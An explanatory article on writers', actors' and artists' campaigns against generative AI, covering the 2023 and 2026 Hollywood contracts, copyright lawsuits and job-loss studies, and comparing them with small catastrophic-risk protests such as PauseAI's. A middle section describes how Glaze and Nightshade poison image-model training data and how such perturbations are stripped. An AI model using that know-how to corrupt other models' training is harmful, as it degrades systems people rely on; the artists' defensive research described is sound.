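# Writers', actors' and artists' protests over generative AI, and how they compare with activism about catastrophic AI risk

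## Why did writers and performers strike over AI, and what did they win?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, professional writers, actors, artists and musicians have fought the use of generative AI in their trades through strikes, contracts, open letters, lobbying and lawsuits. The biggest of these fights came in 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors shut down much of American film and television production for months. A separate movement, catastrophic-risk activism, campaigns to pause, ban or strictly control advanced AI because it might cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its street protests have stayed far smaller.

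The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA led the Hollywood strikes. The WGA consists of two linked unions, West and East, for film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, including actors, voice performers and broadcasters. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents more than 350 producers, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon. According to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*, the writers' contract normally lasts three years and sets base pay, staffing and residuals, which are payments to writers when a film or show is reused.

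When a contract is about to run out, the union can ask its members to authorise a strike. A yes vote lets the leadership call one if talks fail. Members vote again on whether to accept any deal. A strike differs from a march that anyone may join, because the union calls it and expects every covered member to stop working.

### What the 2023 strikes were about

Nearly 98% of the writers who voted in April 2023 authorised a strike. Some 11,500 writers walked out on 2 May and returned on 27 September, after 148 days. Actors also voted to authorise a strike, with 97.91% of nearly 65,000 ballots in favour on a turnout of 47.69%. SAG-AFTRA's *Historic Dual Strike 2023* (2023) dates the start of the actors' strike to 14 July. It lasted 118 days, and both unions were on strike together for almost eleven weeks.

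Snow (2026) recalled in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that AI was on the picket signs. It was also one of fifteen items that the WGA (2023) listed on 1 May as still open when the writers walked out. Most of the other fourteen concerned pay, staffing and streaming. The table shows some of the main ones, with the outcomes that the WGA (2023) published in September.

| Issue | Writers' demand | Studios' offer, 1 May | Settlement, 25 September |
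|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in minimum pay over three years | 6%, 5%, 5% | 4%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 4%, 3.5% for most rates |
| Writers on a series of 7 to 12 episodes | 7 to 9 | No counter-offer | 5 |
| Residual for widely watched streaming shows | New payment tied to viewing | No counter-offer | 50% bonus if a fifth of US subscribers watch within 90 days |
| Foreign residual, largest streaming services | 150% of the base | 60% | 90% |
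| AI | No AI writing or rewriting, no AI source material, no training on members' scripts | Annual meetings about technology | Limits on AI writing; training left open |
| Estimated value per year | $429 million | $86 million | $233 million |

The offer of annual meetings probably hurt the studios more than a flat refusal would have, because writers could see from it that the companies wanted to use AI without restrictions. But the studios had also refused to make a counter-offer on seven of the fifteen items, none of which was AI. Later in the strike, the AMPTP said that the two sides were close on AI and that the writers would not compromise on mandatory staffing. This is one side's account, given during the dispute, but it is consistent with the Guild's own magazine, Written By, which calls AI "a factor" in the strike.

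In SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), the actors' negotiators asked for an 11% raise in the first year (the studios offered 5%), a share of streaming revenue, higher caps on pension and health contributions, and an increase in the penalties for missed meal breaks, which had stayed the same since 1961. On AI, they wanted informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a digital replica, a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness.

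The same document contained the most famous claim of the dispute, that studios wanted to scan a background actor, pay for half a day, and use the likeness forever without consent. The AMPTP's *Statement from Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* denied this, and maintained that the studios' proposal allowed use only in the film the actor was hired for, with any other use requiring consent and payment. The union had presented its version in a mock dialogue in which it wrote both parts, so it is weak evidence of what the studios had proposed in writing. Snow was still repeating the claim as fact three years later.

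### A writer with an AI draft, an extra with a scan

Under the writers' contract, AI is not a writer, so nothing it generates can be "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers pay and credit. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to.

Without the 2023 contract's AI terms, a studio could generate a screenplay with a chatbot, hire a writer to fix it, and call the job a rewrite, which is far cheaper than a new script. Brookings put the top minimum for an original high-budget screenplay at just over $160,000, whereas even in 2026 the special minimum for replacing an entire high-budget script was $57,500. Under the contract, the studio must disclose that the draft came from AI. It must also treat the writer as the first writer of the screenplay, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so it cannot pay only a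 rewrite fee. The draft doesn't count as source material either, so it cannot reduce the writer's credit to that of an adapter or deprive them of "separated rights", such as payment for sequels. However, the rule covers only AI text that has not already been published or exploited, which on its face leaves out a published AI-written novel.

The terms for actors are more complicated. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer who wants to scan a background actor, or extra, normally has to give 48 hours' notice and describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract. Time spent on the scan counts as work time, and an actor who comes in only for the scan gets a full day's pay.

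What happens next depends on where the copy appears:

- In the same film, as an extra, the pay for making the replica also covers its use.
- In the same film, as a principal character, the actor gets a principal's pay for the days the part would have taken in person.
- In a different film, the producer must ask again and negotiate a new fee, with the background actor's daily minimum as the floor.

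According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024), the employer owns the scan throughout but cannot use it without consent. General wording in the actor's pay voucher that grants rights to a "simulated likeness and voice" is void where it conflicts with the contract.

The bulletin also addresses the complaint that a scanned extra may get one day's pay for a crowd scene that can take several days to film. The union answers that humans must still fill the number of background jobs the contract covers on each production, so a studio gains little by also paying for replicas. This is a decent answer for the jobs within that number, but it does less for extras who might once have worked in the larger crowd beyond it.

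### What the 2023 deals left out

Neither union won control over training data, the works from which a generative AI system learns. The writers had demanded a ban on training with their scripts. Instead, they got a sentence in which the WGA (2023) "reserves the right to assert" that such training is already illegal or against the contract. That sentence preserved the option of a future legal claim (others were already suing over training data) but placed no restrictions on the studios. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the actors' deal did not prohibit training on performances either. The studios promised the actors regular meetings about possible payment.

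The actors also failed to keep out synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that are not copies of any particular real performer. A studio that wanted one had to notify the union and bargain over it. If it prompted the software with a real actor's name and facial features, it also needed that actor's consent. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union, thought these terms hopelessly weak and wanted synthetic performers banned. She urged members to vote yes only "if they don't want to work anymore." Critics also objected that producers could still make a scan a condition of the job. This objection seems harder to answer, because a right to refuse does little for an extra who loses the day's work by using it.

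Some members objected more to the timing than to any one clause. "We gave our leaders all the leverage they needed to win real gains," one of them told The New Republic after four months on strike. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, answered the doubters in an interview with Marketplace (2023), saying that members now had "an explicit right to grant or withhold their consent". The union's president, Fran Drescher, called the AI terms the most progressive ever written. Even if both were right about 2023, they had not answered Bateman, because a right to consent only protects actors whom a studio still wants to copy.

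Writers supported their contract more strongly than actors supported theirs. NPR (2023) reported that writers approved their contract with 99% in favour. Actors approved theirs with 78.33% in favour, and SAG-AFTRA put turnout at 38.15%.

### The video game strike

The 2023 strikes were about many issues, but the next one was mostly about AI. It covered people who provide voices and movement for video games, including stunt and motion-capture performers. SAG-AFTRA members had authorised the strike in September 2023 with 98.32% of the vote, when pay and safety were also in dispute. By the time it began on 26 July 2024, the companies said 24 of 25 proposals had been settled, including wage increases.

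The two sides still disagreed about whom the AI protections would cover. A voice actor's replica is usually recognisable, but a performer who plays a monster or lends a fighting style to twenty different soldiers may be unrecognisable in the finished game. The union feared that companies would treat such work as data they were free to reuse. The companies insisted that their offer already provided for consent and fair pay for every performer under the contract.

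The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and on 9 July members ratified the new Interactive Media Agreement with about 95% in favour. Pay rose immediately by 15.17%. Companies must get consent for a digital replica and disclose how they use it, and performers can suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Without the right to suspend consent, a strike could lose much of its force, because a studio with a usable replica of a striking performer could continue without their labour.

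SAG-AFTRA had already secured the same protection in its three-year commercials contract, under which a strike suspends consent to new replica performances (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Advertisers also need the union's permission to train generative AI on members' work, a requirement the actors could not win from the film studios.

### 2026: new contracts without a strike

Both Hollywood contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and this time neither the writers nor the actors went on strike. The writers settled first, agreeing to a four-year contract instead of a three-year one. Their main worry was the health fund, which had been losing income as jobs disappeared while its in-network costs rose by 13% a year. The WGA estimates that the new contract will bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions.

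The writers kept the 2023 AI terms and gained one new provision. A company that licenses their scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The Guild had wanted guaranteed payment but did not get it, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). One reason may be that the law was unsettled. An observer quoted in TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* thought studios would hold off on licensing until their lawyers were sure of their legal position.

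The actors got a similar notice clause. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), it applies only when a producer sells a licence to an unaffiliated company for a publicly available AI system. A studio that trains an in-house model on its own films would apparently not have to notify the union.

More of the argument was about synthetic performers. In 2025 the production company Particle6 introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", and Hollywood reacted angrily. SAG-AFTRA went into the 2026 talks with a proposal known as the "Tilly tax". *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) described it as a fee that would have made a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one. The union already had a similar fee in advertising, where a commercial that mixes human and synthetic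 performers requires a payment of one and a half session fees, plus other charges, into the benefit funds.

The film studios rejected the tax. Two studio sources told TheWrap it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*). Instead, the union accepted a test under which studios agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless they can show that it brings "significant additional value" to the production, compared with both a human in person and a digital replica of a real actor. Crabtree-Ireland argued that a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, and a real actor gets paid for it, so few cases should pass.

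A producer who wants to try must notify the union and bargain. If they cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expected the whole process to take about a month, a delay that would cause problems for a production that had already booked a soundstage.

In the worst case, the new system costs a studio more than the tax would have. But the tax would have been a known bill due every time, while the new system relies on a phrase that the two sides left undefined. Crabtree-Ireland considers the vagueness useful because a company cannot be sure how an arbitrator will rule. The union cannot be sure either. He told France 24 (*Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026) that the result was short of a complete prohibition but "a very strong disincentive", which sounds about right.

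The smaller changes are firmer. Producers cannot use replicas to replace striking actors where the use requires consent. For films that start shooting from July 2027, they need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. They must have an "articulable business reason" before asking to scan someone, although they need not give it unless asked. This addresses a small part of the 2023 complaint about compulsory scans.

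### Did the unions give up the fight?

Far fewer people voted on these contracts than on the last ones. Screen Daily reported that 4,738 of more than 11,000 writers voted, down from about 9,000 in 2023. Turnout among actors fell by half, to 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Of those who voted, 90.38% of the writers and 91.42% of the actors approved their contracts.

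The harshest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which accused the WGA of surrendering "without even the pretense of a fight" because its leaders had not asked members for a strike authorisation. The site is partisan, but it is right about the omission. A union gives up little by holding an authorisation vote, and the vote tends to make employers negotiate more seriously. The site also warned that a four-year deal would put writers and actors on different bargaining schedules and let management divide them. But the actors also signed for four years, and the two contracts will expire two months apart in 2030, as they did in 2026.

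Low turnout alone is poor evidence of surrender. People are more likely to vote when they have just spent months without pay, and they have little reason to vote on a deal that everyone expects to pass. Crabtree-Ireland credited the 2023 strikes with making the studios easier to deal with. A less flattering explanation probably matters more for the writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described an industry still worn down from 2023, and with work scarce and health cover at risk, another long strike would have been hard to ask of anyone.

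The length of the contracts may matter more than the turnout. Labour peace was the studios' top priority in 2026, as RedShark News observed, and the actors gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030, however capable the software becomes by then.

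## What have artists, authors and musicians done without a strike?

A strike works when an employer needs the strikers' labour. Most illustrators, novelists and recording artists are freelancers, and the AI companies that copy their work do not employ them. If every illustrator stopped drawing, a company could still train on the billions of pictures it has already collected. Freelancers in the United States also face a legal risk that Hollywood's writers did not, because antitrust law can treat independent contractors who jointly refuse work as competitors fixing prices. So they have put pressure on the companies in other ways, mostly through websites, governments and courts.

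### From ArtStation to Washington

ArtStation is a portfolio site where artists look for work in films and games. People using image generators had learned to add "trending on ArtStation" to their prompts to push the software towards the polished look of the site's most popular pictures. When AI-generated pictures began to appear on the site's front page in December 2022, its users flooded it with a red "no" sign over the letters "AI". PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reported that thousands of users had posted the sign by 14 December, whereas The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) put the number of artists in the hundreds. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* counted thousands of uploads within a week, but one artist can upload several times, so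 the number of people is uncertain.

ArtStation responded with a tag that artists could use to forbid AI training on their work. The tag was off by default, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*, and some users deleted their accounts over it. Comic-Con later went much further and banned AI work from its art show within 24 hours of artists' objections, 404 Media reported, but banning it from one show is a small concession for a convention.

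The Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design characters and worlds for films and games, raised more than $270,000 online for a lobbyist in Washington, according to Briefly's *Why these artists won't back down*. The association's fundraising page, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, describes an evening in a congressional office building where artists demonstrated their work to about 80 members of Congress, staff and others. The artists included Karla Ortiz, who has designed for Marvel films. Ortiz (2023) told a Senate hearing that July that AI companies used artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation".

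Artists' groups have continued to lobby on a modest scale. In December 2025 the Concept Art Association (2025) asked supporters to pack a hearing on a California bill, AB-412, and give 15-second comments. Two months later the Graphic Artists Guild began a campaign of messages to Congress, arguing that AI will get worse without good human work to learn from, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association (2026). Congress has still not decided whether AI companies need permission to train on people's work.

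### Glaze and Nightshade

Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago released two programs, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024, that artists could use without waiting for lawmakers. Both make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but an AI model that trains on it learns something false.

Glaze protects an artist's style. An image model represents a picture as a long list of numbers, which capture features such as texture and brushwork. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how Glaze changes these numbers. The program first picks a style from artists whose work is out of copyright, different enough from the user's own to mislead a model but close enough to keep the changes faint. It makes a copy of the picture in that style, then adjusts the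 original until its numbers resemble the copy's, while keeping the visible change below a limit the artist sets.

*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) explains that Nightshade attacks the link between words and pictures. If enough training pictures labelled "dog" look like cats to the model, it will start to generate cats when someone asks for a dog. Shan and colleagues, who built both programs, reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could spoil the results for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator.

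Neither program now offers reliable protection. Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, defeated Glaze with steps as simple as adding noise to a picture and enlarging it. Foerster and colleagues (2025) then built LightShed, which can detect and remove the alterations because they follow patterns that recur from picture to picture. A picture also keeps only the protection it had when it was posted, while the removal tools keep improving. Glaze may still deter a casual imitator who won't bother to remove the alterations, but it doesn't protect pictures that companies collected before it existed.

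### The 2024 statement and the fight over UK law

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, resigned from a senior job at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, because it was training on copyrighted work without paying for it. On 22 October 2024 he published a one-sentence statement that called unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people behind the works. It opened with 10,000 signatures and soon passed 25,000, according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*. More than 1,000 of the first 15,000 signers were music creators, and Complete Music Update's *1000+ music creators back statement* (2024) listed Thom Yorke and Nitin Sawhney among them. Publishers Weekly later reported a total of nearly 50,000. Anyone could sign in a minute, so the total is better evidence of how widely people agreed than of how much they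 would do about it.

RouteNote's *19,000+ creatives voice shared concern over AI training* credited part of the effort to the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry groups launched in March 2023. In its principles, the campaign accepts AI as a tool but calls for licences before anyone uses a copyrighted work or a performer's voice and likeness. It opposes new copyright exceptions for AI developers. It also asks for transparency, copyright protection only for human creativity, and representation for creators when governments make policy.

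In December 2024 the UK government proposed such an exception, which would let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios. The track titles, read in order, form a message to the government not to legalise "music theft", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Damon Albarn, Kate Bush among 1,000+ artists to release silent album*. Richards reported in Rolling Stone UK that the profits from the 12 tracks went to the charity Help Musicians. LexisNexis reported that Paul McCartney later added a recording, two minutes and 45 seconds long, of a studio that is silent except for some clicking.

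On 3 April 2025, authors protested outside Meta's London office after reports that the company had trained its models on LibGen, a pirate library with more than 7.5 million books. Pheby (2025), in *Authors hold protest against Meta for 'stealing' work to train AI*, put the crowd at around 100 people, and LoveReading put it at over 150. Both figures are small for a cause led by bestselling novelists.

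The campaign did stop the government's plan. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, said that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation had come from the creative side, and many repeated template letters. But some AI developers also opposed the plan, because they thought it was stricter than the law in other countries. The fight in Parliament probably mattered at least as much as the consultation. Slaughter and May (2026) described how the two Houses sent a data bill back and forth until the government agreed to publish the report.

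The government has not replaced the plan. Copying for commercial AI training in the UK still requires a licence (Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking*, 2026), but this gives limited protection because developers can train in countries with looser rules. Getty Images, the picture agency, faced this problem when it sued Stability AI in London. It dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, lost most of its remaining claims in the High Court in 2025, and then went to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

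Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*, petitioned for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) which minister was now responsible for the subject and what had become of a consultation on digital replicas due that summer. On 30 November the performers' union Equity published a letter calling for a legal right to object to unauthorised replicas. Equity counted more than 5,000 signatures from its members, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

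### What the lawsuits allege

By June 2026 people and companies had filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, most of them over copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who’s Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). The complaints describe copying at up to three points. A company first gathers the works by scraping websites or downloading pirate libraries. It copies them again in training, when the software adjusts billions of internal settings to get better at predicting text or reconstructing pictures. The finished model may then output a copy or near-copy of a work. A company can have a good defence at one point and none at another.

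The usual defence is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies generally copy whole works, many of them highly creative, so they rely mainly on purpose and market effect. They argue that the purpose of training is "transformative", meaning that it uses the work for something new. OpenAI and Microsoft maintain that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them.

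*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that how a company got books can matter more than how it used them. Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, but he left the piracy claim to a jury because Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. The company tried to pause the case and appeal, but Alsup refused and accused it of seeking a "sweeping rule" that would excuse piracy, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*.

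Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each of the about 482,460 books covered. Legal fees come out first, and authors usually share the rest with their publishers. If fees took a fifth and the publisher took half of the remainder, an author would receive about $1,240.

US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. A jury could therefore have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion, and the upper figure would have threatened the company's existence. Authors whose books did not have a timely US copyright registration got nothing. Some class members objected to the deal, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California dealt with their filings in April (*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2026). The court gave final approval in July, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The settlement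 compensates authors for piracy but gives them no say over training on books that a company buys.

### Why market harm matters

The most obvious way a model can hurt the market for a book is by reproducing it. OpenAI says this hardly ever happens. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This figure comes from the defendant and leaves out close paraphrase.

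Authors also say they have lost licence fees. This argument is somewhat circular, since a company owes a fee only if its copying was not fair use. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, added the practical objection that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. But the talent agency Creative Artists Agency told the same court, in a brief that Cate Blanchett joined, that training licences are workable.

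The most disputed harm is "market dilution", in which a model floods the market with competing books without copying any particular one. Judge Vince Chhabria took this seriously in a case against Meta in June 2025. He ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence, but he thought that training without permission would often be illegal. Alsup had rejected the idea two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well will produce more rival authors. Sag calls dilution a speculative, collective harm that copyright law is badly suited to address because it deals with individual works. He may be right about the law, but dilution is also the legal argument closest to what most illustrators fear, since a client can use Midjourney instead of hiring an illustrator even if the images don't resemble that illustrator's work.

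On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the AI company ROSS Intelligence on fair use. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. Williams notes that the judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling helps authors mainly where a product does the same job as the work it copied.

The biggest test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild and The New York Times filed two of them in 2023. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counted 56 outside briefs. SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds supported the plaintiffs, so the unions are now going to court for the control over training that they did not get in 2023. OpenAI's supporters included library associations and the Authors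 Alliance, which also speaks for writers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the US government's brief was among 20 that OpenAI quoted in its favour. Both sides have asked Stein to decide without a trial. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), they finished their written arguments in November, and he has not yet scheduled a hearing.

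Musicians are also waiting for the outcome of music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. In October, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

### The artists' case, and the studios'

Visual artists sued first and have waited longest. In January 2023 Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought *Andersen v. Stability AI* against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway. They allege that the companies trained image generators on their pictures, taken from a collection of billions that others had scraped from the web. The image companies have another defence besides fair use. In a separate suit over 104,000 car photographs, three of them argued that the outputs copied only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*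 (2026)). That argument is a serious problem for artists, because copyright protects particular pictures but not a style.

The artists wanted Ben Zhao as their expert, but Orrick (2025), in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, upheld a ruling that he could not see the companies' most confidential material because he had released tools meant to disrupt their products, though he could still testify. The artists have twice asked for more time this year, and the hearing on whether they can sue as a class and whether the case needs a trial is now set for 29 September 2027. The case has no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

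Hollywood's studios, which writers and actors struck against in 2023, have since begun opposing AI companies too. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters, and Warner Bros. followed. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported in the autumn that Midjourney must copy the training data for five versions of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. That could show exactly what the company copied, which individual artists have struggled to find out. In February 2026 the studios' trade association also condemned Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, and SAG-AFTRA backed the association.

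The alliance is narrow. The studios object to other companies copying their films, but they have not promised to stop using AI themselves. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, reported that Midjourney has demanded that the studios disclose how they use AI.

### How much work have they lost?

The best evidence of losses comes from freelance websites, where researchers can see jobs and payments before and after a new AI system appears. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers whose work AI could do with others on the same large platform whose work it could not. After ChatGPT came out, writers and editors got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, designers and illustrators got 3.7% fewer jobs and earned 9.4% less. Having strong past reviews did not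 protect freelancers from these losses.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) measured changes in the number of jobs that clients advertised. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators arrived, relative to work that depends on manual skills. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The two studies measure different things, since a client can stop advertising small jobs without any one freelancer losing a fifth of their income. Both cover only the first months after the release of software far weaker than today's, and neither shows whether people found work elsewhere.

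In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members and received about 800 replies. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. These figures rely on members' own judgments about the cause, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Similarly, McKernan told Fortune (2023) that she was $200 short on rent, but that alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to AI.

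Creators' fears go well beyond their losses so far. In the same survey, 78% of illustrators and 65% of fiction writers expected AI to reduce their future income. For musicians, campaigners most often quote a forecast that 24% of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. It comes from a study commissioned in 2024 by CISAC, which represents the societies that collect royalties. Neither freelance study can test that forecast, because novelists and recording artists live largely on royalties, which do not appear in job listings.

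## Why did these fights mobilize people when activism about catastrophic risk stayed small?

Creative workers have mostly fought AI to protect their livelihoods. PauseAI, probably the best-known group in catastrophic-risk activism, asks people to act because they might otherwise die. It wants an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI until developers can make it safe.

### From two protesters to about a thousand

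PauseAI UK, the group's British branch, held its first protest in 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office. Alistair Stewart organised it, and Joseph Miller, now the branch's director, attended. "There were just the two of us," Miller recalled in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026).

Growth was slow for the next two years, at the end of which PauseAI reported just over 600 members, with chapters in 13 countries. As of mid-2025, the British branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026).

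On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through King's Cross in London with Pull the Plug, a new group more concerned with the harm AI already does. PauseAI (2026) announced a turnout of more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak at 300 and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 over the whole day. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) described only 100 people at the warm-up rally of what was evidently the same event. Miller himself called the figure of 300 highly uncertain.

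In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The news was also full of reports of AI agents that had hacked companies. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The group protested outside Downing Street in mid-September, on a Tuesday according to Foot and a Wednesday according to IBTimes UK.

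Its next big march, on 21 November, went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gave the same figure and noted that PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only "hundreds".

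Earlier in the year Miller had written that attendance was doubling roughly every seven months. A commenter objected that this rested on a handful of protests, and that half the February crowd had come through Pull the Plug. Miller largely agreed, and said nobody should take the seven months as a precise number. Still, it is a useful yardstick. Doubling at that rate from 300 in February would have produced a crowd of a little over 700 by 21 November. So if 1,000 is right, the September surge lifted the march only modestly above the pace it was already on. (Starting from the 150 or so whom the commenter credited to PauseAI, the jump looks much bigger.)

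Protesters also gathered in the United States on the morning of Thursday 17 September 2026, for a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Many possible supporters would have been at work. Another group, StopAI, asks much more of its members, and few people will go that far for any cause. Some members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's office until police arrested them, and Guido Reichstadter, one of the group's founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025.

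### Strikers, marchers and signatures

The table compares each kind of action only with others of the same kind. Comparing 11,500 striking writers with 1,000 marchers would be a misleading measure of each cause's popularity, because many of those writers may never have picketed.

| Kind of action | Creative workers | Catastrophic-risk campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | About 11,500 writers in 2023, then the actors | None |
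| March or rally during a strike | Thousands at a WGA rally in Los Angeles, June 2023 | None |
| March or rally without a strike | 100 to 150 or so outside Meta in London, April 2025 | About 300 in February 2026, shared with another group; hundreds to 1,000 that November |
| Signatures | Nearly 50,000 on the 2024 statement about training data | More than 100,000 on a 2025 statement about superintelligence |

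The last entry is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has also funded PauseAI. The statement called for a ban on building AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

Outside the strikes, the gap mostly disappears, and in some comparisons it reverses. The protest by bestselling novelists outside Meta's office drew fewer people than PauseAI UK's later protest at Downing Street. The main things to explain are why writers and actors could strike, and why people worried about extinction haven't managed anything on that scale.

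### Why people leave it to others

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic answer, the free-rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a pause on AI would save everyone, it would save the people who stayed at home as well as the people who marched. One more marcher hardly changes the chance of a pause but gives up a Saturday. So a person can sincerely want a pause, and even expect to die without one, and still leave the marching to others. Olson expected the problem to get worse as the group that benefits gets larger, and PauseAI claims to act for all of humanity.

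Olson argued that large groups can overcome the free-rider problem if they can punish people who don't take part or reward those who do. Unions can do both. The WGA later expelled the film director Park Chan-wook for writing during the 2023 strike. A strike vote also shows each writer, before walking out, that nearly all the others intend to do the same. PauseAI has no comparable power over anyone. Campaigners for a march on Washington tried to create a substitute for a strike vote by asking people to pledge to march only if 100,000 signed, but an early count found little more than 1,000 names.

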